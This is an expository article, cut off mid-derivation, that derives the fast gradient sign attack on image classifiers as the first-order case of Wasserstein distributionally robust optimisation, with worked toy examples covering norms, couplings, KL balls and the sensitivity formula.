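# The Fast Gradient Sign Method as a First-Order Case of Wasserstein Robust Optimisation

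## Adversarial examples, gradients and distances between distributions

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack on machine-learning classifiers. It takes an input that a classifier labels correctly, such as a photograph, and shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, whichever way increases the classifier's error. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a branch of optimisation and statistics in which one prepares for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the observed one. FGSM came out of a 2014 argument about why neural networks are fragile, which did not involve distances between distributions. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, derived FGSM as a special case of an attack on the distributional problem. Following the derivation requires some calculus, a fact about norms, and a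 way of measuring how far apart two datasets are.

### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns a score for each of m classes. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on adjustable parameters θ, and a neural network may have millions of them.

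The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on input x when the true label is y. Most image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. The softmax function computes the probabilities from the classifier's scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

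Training lowers the average loss over a dataset by changing θ. Each step computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the vector of derivatives. An attacker keeps θ fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the n coordinates of x. The resulting input gradient, ∇J, measures how much the loss would rise for a tiny increase in each pixel. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure used in training, also computes this gradient, so obtaining it takes little computation.

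Logistic regression shows how the gradient in the weights differs from the gradient in the input. For an input x with label y, equal to +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. If s is the probability the model gives to the wrong label, then the gradient in the weights is −y s x, a multiple of the input, and the gradient in the input is −y s w, a multiple of the weights. An attacker can therefore work out which way to change the input from the weights and the label.

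### The fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers first found such inputs for neural networks by running a computationally intensive optimiser on each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas many had suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

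Their argument starts from a single linear unit with output w·x. Add a perturbation v to the input and the output changes by w·v. Suppose that no coordinate of v may exceed δ in size. (Goodfellow and colleagues write ε for this budget.) The best choice is to push each coordinate by the full δ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output then rises by

δ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = δ‖w‖₁.

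If the n weights have average magnitude m, the output changes by δmn. This effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than δ. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights have equal magnitude and each pixel changes by δ with a random sign, the typical effect is only δm√n. On the 784-pixel images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the chosen signs therefore have 28 times the effect of random ones.

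To carry the idea over to a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near x by its linear approximation, in which ∇J plays the part of w. That gives FGSM:

x ↦ x + δ sgn(∇J),

where sgn returns +1, −1 or 0 for each coordinate. One gradient, one step.

FGSM worked well against the networks of the time. On MNIST, with δ = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits, even though δ is a quarter of the pixel range, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. On a photograph from ImageNet, a δ of 0.007 changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the period, and a viewer could not see the difference. Evaluators have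 since moved on to attacks such as projected gradient descent, which takes many gradient-sign steps where FGSM takes one, and AutoAttack, which combines several methods.

The fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression. The loss is an increasing function of −y(w·x + b), which is linear in x, so the step −δy sgn(w) increases the loss as much as possible within the budget. For a logistic model that distinguished threes from sevens, this step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

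Goodfellow and colleagues offered some direct evidence that deep networks also behave almost linearly. They moved one MNIST image along the sign direction by varying δ. The class scores of a maxout network followed conspicuously straight segments, and the network misclassified the image over long ranges of δ. Later work has corrected this account on two points.

The growth with n is slower than the formula δmn suggests, because m depends on n. A network's weights are usually initialised with a variance of about 1/n, so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has magnitude 1/√n, and δmn becomes δ√n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved this square-root growth for most common feedforward architectures at the start of training. In their experiments it persisted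 after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it. An image with four times as many pixels therefore leaves a network about twice as exposed, rather than four times as the original argument implied.

The second correction concerns linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear functions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces between an image and its FGSM counterpart. It found many pieces, which tended to be more densely packed than along random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation of the assumption behind the linear explanation. The finding does refute the strict version, in which the network is one linear function around each input. A looser version may still hold, since neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes and an attacker needs only the gradient at x to predict the loss a short distance away. Simon-Gabriel and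 colleagues found that such first-order predictions were close to the damage they measured.

### Norms and dual norms

The limit "no pixel may change by more than δ" is one choice among many, and the sign in FGSM comes entirely from it. A norm assigns a length to a vector. For r from 1 upwards, the ℓ_r norm of v is

(|v₁|^r + … + |v_n|^r)^(1/r).

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. As r grows, the largest coordinate dominates the ℓr norm, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The ground norm, written ‖v‖, is the norm used to measure how far an input has moved.

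Now fix a gradient g and ask for the step v, with ‖v‖ at most δ, that makes g·v as large as possible. To first order, g·v is the increase in the loss. The answer is δ times the dual norm of g, which is by definition

‖g‖∗ = the largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The dual of ℓ_r is ℓ_s, where 1/r + 1/s = 1. So ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals.

When g = (3, −4) and δ = 0.1, the steps v permitted under the ℓ∞ norm fill a square, with each coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1. The quantity to maximise is 3v₁ − 4v₂. The coordinates vary independently, so v₁ should be 0.1, because its coefficient is positive, and v₂ should be −0.1, because its coefficient is negative. The best step is therefore δ sgn(g), a corner of the square, and the gain is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. In n dimensions, each term g_i v_i is likewise at most δ|g_i|, and v_i = δ sgn(g_i) attains that bound.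 Other ground norms give other steps.

| Ground norm | Best step for g = (3, −4), δ = 0.1 | First-order gain | Dual norm of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | ℓ1 norm, 7 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | ℓ2 norm, 5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | ℓ∞ norm, 4 |

Under an ℓ2 constraint the best step points along the gradient, and under an ℓ1 constraint it changes only the most sensitive coordinate. The ℓ∞ step depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so g = (0.001, −400) would give the same step, (0.1, −0.1).

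A budget of 0.1 permits much more movement under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, so the gains in the table do not show that ℓ∞ attacks are inherently worse. On CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 coordinates each, a sign step of size δ has an ℓ2 length of about 55δ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying the budget by n^(1/r) when comparing norms, to keep the typical change per pixel constant.

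### Couplings and Wasserstein distances

A norm measures how far one input moves, but studying a classifier's average loss over altered data requires a distance between whole datasets. To define one, researchers usually treat a dataset of N labelled inputs as a probability distribution, called the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each labelled input.

A coupling specifies how the points of one distribution correspond to the points of another. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs whose first members follow one distribution and whose second members follow the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) compares the distributions to two piles of sand and the coupling to a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. For two datasets, the plan is a table whose entry π_ij is the amount of probability moved from point i of the first to point j of the second.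 Each row adds up to the probability at its starting point, and each column adds up to the probability at its destination. A plan may split the probability at one point among several destinations.

The Wasserstein distance of order p between distributions P and Q is the cost of the cheapest plan, with distances averaged in a particular way:

W_p(P, Q) = the minimum over all couplings π of ( Σ π_ij ‖x_i − x′_j‖^p )^(1/p).

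A small example makes this concrete. Ignore labels for the moment and use the ℓ∞ ground norm. Let one dataset consist of a₁ = (0.2, 0.2) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the other of b₁ = (0.3, 0.1) and b₂ = (0.5, 0.7). The four distances are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each point carries probability ½. If an amount t goes from a₁ to b₁, then ½ − t must go from a₁ to b₂, and the column sums force the same amounts on a₂: t to b₂ and ½ − t to b₁. For p = 1 the cost is

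0.1t + 0.3t + (0.5 + 0.5)(½ − t) = 0.5 − 0.6t.

It is smallest at t = ½, where no point splits, so W_1 = 0.2. The same pairing is best for p = 2, where the distance is √((0.01 + 0.09)/2), or about 0.224.

The best plan never has to split a point when the two datasets have equal size and equal weights. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) proves this by showing that the possible plans form a polytope whose corners are the one-to-one pairings, and that a linear cost reaches its minimum at a corner. Economists call the search for the lowest-cost pairing the assignment problem, as does *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026). Splitting does matter for distributions in general, where a plan may move half of an image's probability and leave the other half in place.

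As p increases, long moves weigh more heavily. In the limit p = ∞, only the longest move counts, however little probability it carries. Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni (2025), in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance*, characterise W_∞ as the smallest threshold at which some plan can move all the probability without any move exceeding the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 permits only the move from a₁ to b₁, so the probability at a₂ cannot be moved. A threshold of 0.3 also permits the move from a₂ to b₂, so W_∞ = 0.3. The distance in the example rises with p, from 0.2 to 0.224 to 0.3, and for any pair of distributions it never falls as p increases.

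Wasserstein distances of different orders can differ greatly. Suppose that the images in a dataset of 10,000 lie far apart, and that an attacker moves one of them by 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. Then W_1 is 0.00003, W_2 is 0.003 and W_∞ is 0.3. A limit on W_∞ restricts every image separately, as FGSM's budget does, whereas a limit on W_2 restricts an average over the dataset, so an attacker can change a few images a lot and many others slightly. Bai and colleagues therefore interpret p as setting the flexibility across images and r as setting it across pixels.

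### A cost that forbids changing labels

The data are pairs (x, y), and the distance has to deal with y. If an attacker could change labels cheaply, the worst nearby dataset would be an uninteresting one in which correctly classified images carry wrong labels. FGSM changes the picture of a three and still counts "three" as the right answer. Bai and colleagues build this rule into the ground cost:

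d((x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)) = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ if y₁ = y₂, and ∞ otherwise.

Optimal transport theory allows infinite costs. A plan that moves any probability from one label to another has infinite cost, so it is never optimal when a plan with finite cost exists.

Labels can change the distance between the two small datasets above considerably. Let a₁ be a three and a₂ a seven. If b₁ is a three and b₂ a seven, the distance stays the same. If b₁ is the seven and b₂ the three, the closer pairing is ruled out, so a₁ must be matched with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, and the distance is 0.5 for every p. If both b₁ and b₂ are threes, the probability at a₂ can't be moved to a point with the same label, so the distance is infinite.

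Every distribution at a finite distance from the data therefore has the same proportion of each class. This makes the cost suitable for modelling an attacker who tampers with images, but it excludes even slight mislabelling or shifts in how common each class is. The cost also assumes that the true label survives the alteration, which is safe for small δ but doubtful once the changes are large enough to make a person read a three as an eight. For regression, where y is continuous and may itself respond to the perturbation, Bai and colleagues note that a different cost would be appropriate.

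## The worst case over a Wasserstein ball of data distributions

A distance between datasets makes it possible to ask how badly a classifier could do on data that resemble the data at hand. Keep the classifier's parameters fixed, and let P be a reference distribution of labelled inputs, usually the empirical distribution of a training or test set. The Wasserstein ball of radius δ around P contains every distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ δ, where the distance uses the cost that forbids changing labels. The worst-case value is the largest expected loss over the ball:

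V(δ) = sup { E_Q[J(x, y)] : W_p(P, Q) ≤ δ }.

E_Q denotes the average under Q. The supremum, sup, is the least upper bound of a set of numbers, and equals the maximum when there is one. At δ = 0 the ball contains only P, so V(0) is the ordinary average loss. V(δ) never falls as δ grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one.

A toy dataset has two images with one pixel each. The first is a three with pixel value 0.5, and the loss on threes is 7x, where x is the pixel value. The second is a seven with pixel value 0.3, and the loss on sevens is x. The losses are 3.5 and 0.3, so the average loss is V(0) = 1.9. Brightening either pixel raises the loss, and the loss on the three rises seven times as fast.

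Distributionally robust training chooses the parameters θ that make the worst case as small as possible:

min over θ of sup { E_Q[J_θ(x, y)] : W_p(P, Q) ≤ δ }.

A dataset is only a sample, so future inputs may follow a different distribution. If that distribution lies inside the ball, the average loss on those inputs can't exceed V(δ). Notation varies. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, write V(δ) for the value after the minimisation and V(δ, a) for the value at fixed parameters a. The fixed-parameter value is the relevant one for FGSM, because the attacker faces a classifier that is already trained.

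### Separate attacks on each input

For p = ∞, the search over distributions reduces to a separate search around each input:

V(δ) = E_P[ sup { J(x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ } ].

The right-hand side is the average loss when each x is replaced by the worst input within δ of it, which is the pointwise threat model. The proof consists of two inequalities, which are easiest to see for a dataset of N inputs.

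The left side is at most the right side. Take any Q in the ball. There is a coupling of P and Q in which no move is longer than δ and every label stays the same. (*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a theorem that the infimum defining W_∞ is always attained, so a coupling with longest move exactly W_∞ exists.) Let π_ij be the probability that the coupling moves from x_i to x′_j. Whenever π_ij is positive, x′_j lies within δ of x_i, so its loss is at most M_i, the supremum of the loss around x_i. Therefore

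E_Q[J] = Σ π_ij J(x′_j, y_i) ≤ Σ π_ij M_i = (1/N) Σ M_i.

The last step holds because the probabilities leaving each x_i add up to 1/N. The bound holds for every distribution Q in the ball, so V(δ) is at most the average of the M_i.

The right side is at most the left side. When the loss is continuous, each x_i has a point x_i* within δ that attains M_i, because the set of permitted points is closed and bounded. The distribution Q* puts probability 1/N on each (x_i*, y_i). Pairing x_i with x_i* gives a coupling whose longest move is at most δ, so Q* lies in the ball, and its expected loss is the average of the M_i. If the loss has no maximiser, the same argument works with points whose losses are within η of the suprema, as η shrinks to zero.

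In the toy dataset with δ = 0.1, the worst distribution brightens both pixels by 0.1. The losses become 4.2 and 0.4, and V(0.1) = 2.3.

The first inequality also covers couplings that split an input's probability among several destinations, as happens when an attacker chooses perturbations at random. Each part obeys the same bound, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved a general version of this in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. They showed that attackers who apply a fixed map, attackers who randomise and attackers who may pick any distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball can all inflict the same expected loss, provided that the loss is upper semicontinuous. This means that the loss at a point is at least as large as any limit of its values at points approaching it.

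*Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits Gao and colleagues with discovering the equality for discrete distributions in 2017. That year Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, connected it to neural networks. Minimising its right-hand side over θ gives

min over θ of E_P[ max { J_θ(x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ } ],

the saddle-point problem that Madry and colleagues made standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Adversarial training attempts to solve it by attacking each batch of training inputs and then updating the parameters on the altered inputs. Someone who trains this way is therefore already doing distributionally robust optimisation, with a particular choice of distance.

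Even with this equality, the inner maximisation is hard. The loss of a deep network is generally not concave in its input, so an attack may stop at a point far from the worst one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They made the problem easier by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty on distance.

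A "saddle-point problem" also need not have a saddle point. At a saddle point, neither the attacker nor the defender could gain by changing strategy alone. Pydi and Jog proved that one exists for two-class problems in n-dimensional space when the defender may choose any decision region and the loss counts errors. No comparable guarantee holds in general when the defender must choose the parameters of a network.

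### Where the proof needs measurability

For a finite dataset, the proof uses only finite sums. For a general distribution P, such as the unknown distribution that generated the data, it needs two measurability conditions. The worst loss around x must be a measurable function of x, or its average is undefined. The choice of x* must also depend measurably on x, or moving each x to x* does not produce a distribution.

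Measurability can fail because the supremum runs over uncountably many points. The Borel sets are those built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog showed that, in two or more dimensions, for every δ there is a Borel set whose enlargement by δ is not Borel. If a classifier's loss is 1 on such a set and 0 elsewhere, the worst loss within δ is 1 exactly on the enlargement. Since P is defined on Borel sets, the probability of the enlargement may be undefined.

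One repair is to work with universally measurable sets, a larger class to which every Borel probability distribution extends. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves that the supremum of a universally measurable function over a ball is also universally measurable. Another repair is to require moves strictly shorter than δ, as *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) does. The enlarged set is then a union of open balls, so it is open and therefore Borel.

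Neither repair is necessary for a network with a continuous loss and pixel values between 0 and 1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves the equality for any upper semicontinuous loss on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and shows that a Borel choice of x* exists. This result covers continuous losses such as cross-entropy. It also covers the error count of a continuous network if ties between classes count as errors, because the misclassified inputs then form a closed set.

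In an earlier proof, Staib and Jegelka pick a maximiser for each input without checking that the choice is measurable. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) does much the same for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. The finite-valued case includes the pathological classifier above, for which no Borel choice exists. These gaps do not affect FGSM, but they matter for theorems about arbitrary classifiers.

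### Why a finite order gives a stronger attacker

W_p never decreases as p increases, so the W_p ball of radius δ around P contains the W_∞ ball of the same radius. The supremum over the W_p ball is therefore at least as large as the supremum over the W_∞ ball. Staib and Jegelka concluded that an attacker under the distributional threat model is at least as strong as one under the pointwise threat model with the same δ.

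The toy dataset shows how the attacker uses the extra freedom when δ = 0.1.

| Order p | Change to the three | Change to the seven | V(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.6 |

For p = 2 the attacker transfers most of the budget to the three, where each unit of movement does more damage. The root mean square of 0.14 and 0.02 is 0.1, as the constraint requires. For p = 1 the three gets the whole budget.

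The gap can be much larger when the attacker wants errors rather than a higher average loss. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly and gets each one wrong only if an attacker moves it by at least 0.3. A pointwise attacker with δ = 0.1 causes no errors. With the same δ and p = 1, a Wasserstein attacker can move a third of the total probability by 0.3, for an average distance of 0.1, and raise the error rate to 33.3%. With p = 2, the share is 0.01/0.09, or 11.1%.

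A third of ten images is three and a third images, so the worst distribution here has to split one image's probability. An attacker who must produce one altered version of each image can cause only three errors. This restriction has little effect on a large dataset. Staib and Jegelka, simplifying a result of Gao and Kleywegt, show that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, forbidding splits lowers the worst case by at most LD/N, where D bounds how far any single input moves. Up to that error, the distributional problem is to choose N altered inputs that maximise the average loss, subject to a single budget on the p-average of their distances.

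These comparisons hold δ fixed while p changes, so the finite-order attacker can choose from a larger set of distributions. They don't show that finite-order attacks are more realistic, since someone who tampers with one photograph can't use perturbation budget left over from others. Nor do they show that training against the stronger attacker gives a better classifier. A low V(δ) for finite p guarantees a pointwise adversarial loss at least as low, but training may fail to reach a low value against the stronger attacker.

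Staib and Jegelka also saw a possible benefit for unseen data. If the true distribution lies within δ₁ of the training set, then by the triangle inequality any distribution within δ₂ of the true one lies within δ₁ + δ₂ of the training set. A classifier with a low worst-case loss at radius δ₁ + δ₂ would therefore also withstand pointwise attacks of size δ₂ on new inputs.

However, δ₁ may be large. Bai and colleagues use a bound of K exp(−KNε^n) on the probability that a sample of N images lies at least ε from its source distribution, where K depends on p and n. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the factor ε^n is 10^−3072. Unless K is extremely large, the bound gives no assurance at that radius for any dataset people could collect.

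### Kullback–Leibler balls reweight the data

Many robust optimisation methods measure the change in a distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions on a finite set of points, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i),

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of point i. The divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to any point that has none under P. As Bartl and colleagues point out, every distribution in a KL ball around an empirical distribution must therefore sit on the same N data points. An adversary can make some images more common and others rarer, but can't alter an image. Applying FGSM to a photograph almost always produces an image outside the dataset, so the attacked dataset is at infinite KL divergence from the original, however small δ is.

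The two kinds of ball also respond to different features of the loss. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, found the first-order effect for a KL ball. With radius δ², the result is

max { E_Q[J] : KL(Q‖P) ≤ δ² } = E_P[J] + √(2 Var J) δ + O(δ²),

where Var J is the variance of the loss under P and O(δ²) stands for terms of order δ² and smaller. The theorem assumes that J is not constant and that E_P[exp(tJ)] is finite for all t close to zero.

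Lam's derivation starts from the exact form of the worst distribution, which multiplies the probability of each point by a factor proportional to exp(βJ) for some β > 0, so points with higher losses gain weight. For small β, this raises the average loss by about β Var J and produces a divergence of about ½β² Var J. Setting the divergence equal to δ² gives β ≈ δ√(2/Var J), so the average loss rises by about √(2 Var J) δ.

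In the toy dataset the losses are 3.5 and 0.3, so the variance is 2.56 and the coefficient of δ is about 2.26. With δ = 0.1, the KL adversary raises the three's share of the data from 50% to about 57% without changing either pixel, and the average loss rises by about 0.23. The 2-Wasserstein adversary raises the average loss by 0.5 without changing the shares. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the KL budget limits a divergence between probabilities and the Wasserstein budget limits a change in pixel values.

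Lam's coefficient depends on the spread of J over the data, whereas the coefficient for a Wasserstein ball depends on the input gradient ∇J. For p = 2, it is the root mean square of the gradient's dual norm, which is 5 in the toy dataset. Adding 10 to the loss on every three would raise the KL coefficient from 2.26 to 9.33 but leave the Wasserstein coefficient at 5, because the slopes would not change. Bartl and colleagues give the extreme case of a distribution concentrated at one point. A KL adversary has nothing to reweight, but a Wasserstein adversary can still move the point, and the loss rises at a rate equal to the size of its derivative.

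Reweighting can have the same effect as moving the data when P is spread over the whole space. Suppose P is a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ and the loss is linear, θ·x for a fixed vector θ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the worst distribution in the KL ball is the same normal distribution with a shifted mean. The expected loss rises by exactly √2 δ √(θᵀΣθ). A Wasserstein attacker with the ℓ2 ground norm also shifts the data, and raises the expected loss by δ‖θ‖₂.

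The difference lies in the covariance matrix Σ. If the data hardly vary in the direction θ, then θᵀΣθ is close to zero and the KL adversary can raise the expected loss by almost nothing, while the Wasserstein adversary can raise it as much as before. Adversarial perturbations often have a pattern that rarely occurs in natural images, and a KL ball gives little weight to such directions. It is better suited to cases such as a digit reader being given untidy handwriting more often in use than in training. Sinha and colleagues likewise recommend divergences such as KL when the set of possible inputs is fixed, and Wasserstein balls when robustness must extend to unseen inputs.

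### Moving brightness within one image

The phrase "Wasserstein adversarial example" usually refers to an attack that applies optimal transport inside a single image, as in Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019). They treat the image's brightness as mass spread over a grid of pixels, and the attacker moves some of it to other pixels. The transport cost depends on how much brightness moves and how far. In the ball that defines V(δ), the mass is instead probability, and each unit of it belongs to a whole labelled image.

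If a single white pixel on a black background shifts one place to the right, the pixel-transport distance between the two images is small, because the brightness travels only one step. Their ℓ∞ distance is as large as possible, because one pixel goes from white to black and its neighbour from black to white. Conversely, a sign step that brightens every pixel by 0.01 is tiny in the ℓ∞ norm, but no pixel-transport plan can produce it without rescaling, because moving brightness around leaves the total unchanged. The ℓ_r norms also don't depend on the layout of the grid. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way preserves all ℓ_r distances but can change the transport distances.

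One can combine the two constructions by using pixel transport as the ground distance between images and then forming a Wasserstein ball of datasets. Pydi and Jog proved the p = ∞ equality for any complete separable metric space, which includes images of equal total brightness under this distance. The worst case over the ball is again an average of separate attacks, each of which moves brightness within one image. The best small perturbation is generally not a sign step, because the ground norm is no longer ℓ∞.

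## The first-order expansion of the worst case

Finding the worst perturbation of a single image is already NP-hard for ReLU networks, so an exact formula for V(δ) is too much to hope for. Its slope at δ = 0 does have a simple formula. Bartl and colleagues proved that

V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + o(δ), where Υ = (E_P[‖∇J‖∗^q])^(1/q).

Here ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the ground norm, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and o(δ) is an error whose ratio to δ tends to zero. The number Υ (upsilon) is the sensitivity of the worst case. It equals the power mean, with exponent q, of the dual norms of the input gradients at all the data points.

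In the toy dataset of one three and one seven, the slopes are 7 and 1. For p = ∞, q is 1 and Υ is the average slope, 4. For p = 2, Υ is the root mean square, 5. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and Υ approaches the larger slope, 7. The losses are linear, so the expansion has no error. Adding 0.1Υ to V(0) = 1.9 therefore gives the worst-case values found earlier, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6.

Bartl and colleagues propose Υ as a measure of a network's robustness that does not depend on any attack algorithm. However, Υ measures how fast the loss rises, so a classifier can have a small Υ even when its inputs lie close to a decision boundary. Take a logistic model with ‖w‖∗ = 1 whose inputs all satisfy y(w·x + b) = 2. Each input gradient has dual norm 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. Multiplying w and b by 5 leaves the predictions and the distances to the decision boundary unchanged, but reduces the gradient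 norm to 5/(1 + e¹⁰), about 0.0002.

The theorem has several hypotheses:

- The order p is finite and greater than 1.
- The loss has a continuous gradient in x, which grows no faster than |x|^(p−1).
- The data have a finite p-th moment, which is automatic for pixels.
- The permitted inputs form a closed convex set, and the data put no probability on its boundary.
- The ground norm is strictly convex, meaning that its unit ball has no flat faces. This holds for ℓ_r when 1 < r < ∞ but fails for ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

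Bartl and colleagues allow the ground cost to be infinite in some directions, which can enforce the rule against changing labels. Their theorem concerns the value after minimising over the parameters, and restricting the minimisation to a single parameter vector gives the version for a fixed classifier. They use ‖·‖∗ to measure moves and ‖·‖ to measure gradients, the reverse of the notation here.

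### The upper bound

Take any distribution Q in the Wasserstein ball and a coupling π of P and Q whose cost is at most δ. Write v = x′ − x for the move from an input x to its destination x′. The coupling preserves labels, so

E_Q[J] − E_P[J] = E_π[J(x + v, y) − J(x, y)].

The change in the loss along the straight path from x to x + v is the integral of the gradient along that path:

J(x + v, y) − J(x, y) = ∫₀¹ ∇J(x + tv, y)·v dt.

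Two inequalities bound the right-hand side. By the definition of the dual norm, g·v is at most ‖g‖∗‖v‖ for any vector g. Hölder's inequality states that E[AB] ≤ (E[A^q])^(1/q) (E[B^p])^(1/p) for non-negative random quantities A and B. With A as the dual norm of the gradient and B as ‖v‖, they give, for each t between 0 and 1,

E_π[∇J(x + tv, y)·v] ≤ δ (E_π[‖∇J(x + tv, y)‖∗^q])^(1/q),

because the p-average of ‖v‖ is at most δ. Dividing by δ shows that (V(δ) − V(0))/δ is at most the largest q-average of the gradient norm that an attacker can arrange along the paths.

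It remains to show that this average tends to Υ as δ shrinks. Most of the probability can't move far. If a share s of it moves a distance D or more, then δ must be at least s^(1/p)D, so s is at most (δ/D)^p. With p = 2 and δ = 0.01, for example, at most 0.01% of the probability can move by 1 or more. Because the gradient is continuous, it stays close to its value at x for inputs that barely move. The few inputs that move far contribute little because the growth condition limits the q-th power of the gradient norm to growing no faster than |x|^((p−1)q), which is |x|^p, and a bound on the p-Wasserstein distance controls averages of functions that grow at that rate.

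Without the growth condition, the worst case can be infinite. For example, suppose J(x) = x⁴, p = 2 and all the data are at 0. Moving a share δ²/d² of the probability by a distance d uses the whole budget and raises the expected loss by δ²d², which grows without bound as d increases. Cross-entropy on a ReLU network grows at most linearly in x, so it meets the growth condition for every p.

### The map that attains the slope

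The lower bound needs only one attack whose gain is close to δΥ. If Υ = 0 there is nothing to prove, since V(δ) is never below V(0). Otherwise, let h(g) be the unit step best aligned with a non-zero gradient g, so that ‖h(g)‖ = 1 and g·h(g) = ‖g‖∗. For the ℓ2 norm, h(g) is g divided by its length. The attack moves each input by the map

x ↦ x + δ h(∇J) (‖∇J‖∗/Υ)^(q−1),

and leaves inputs with zero gradient where they are. The direction comes from the ground norm, through h. The distance depends on the Wasserstein order, through q, and inputs with steeper losses move further. When p = ∞ the exponent q − 1 is zero, and every input with a non-zero gradient moves by the full δ.

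This map spends exactly the budget. An input moves a distance δ(‖∇J‖∗/Υ)^(q−1), and the average of the p-th power of that distance is

δ^p E_P[‖∇J‖∗^(p(q−1))] / Υ^(p(q−1)).

Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, we have p(q − 1) = q. The numerator is therefore δ^p E_P[‖∇J‖∗^q] = δ^pΥ^q, and dividing by the denominator Υ^q gives δ^p. Its p-th root is δ, so the altered distribution lies in the ball.

To first order, the gain is the average of the gradient times the step. Since ∇J·h(∇J) = ‖∇J‖∗, this is

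δ E_P[‖∇J‖∗ · ‖∇J‖∗^(q−1)] / Υ^(q−1) = δΥ^q/Υ^(q−1) = δΥ.

For a finite dataset, the error in this calculation is o(δ) by the definition of a gradient. For a general distribution, Bartl and colleagues use the continuity and growth of the gradient to take the limit inside the average. The two bounds meet at Υ, which proves the theorem. In the toy dataset with p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the map moves the three by 0.1 × 7/5 = 0.14 and the seven by 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02.

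Strict convexity makes h unique and continuous, but the proof of the lower bound needs only a measurable choice of h. The proof therefore also works for the ℓ∞ norm with h(g) = sgn(g), although the theorem as stated excludes this norm. The theorem also excludes p = ∞, but *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) proves the same expansion for p from 2 to ∞ and any norm, assuming that the second derivatives of the loss are bounded.

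Another way to obtain Υ is to charge the attacker for movement. Let γ be the price of one unit of ‖v‖^p. A duality theorem, which García Trillos and García Trillos quote from earlier work, states that

V(δ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γδ^p + E_P[ sup over x′ of ( J(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖^p ) ] }.

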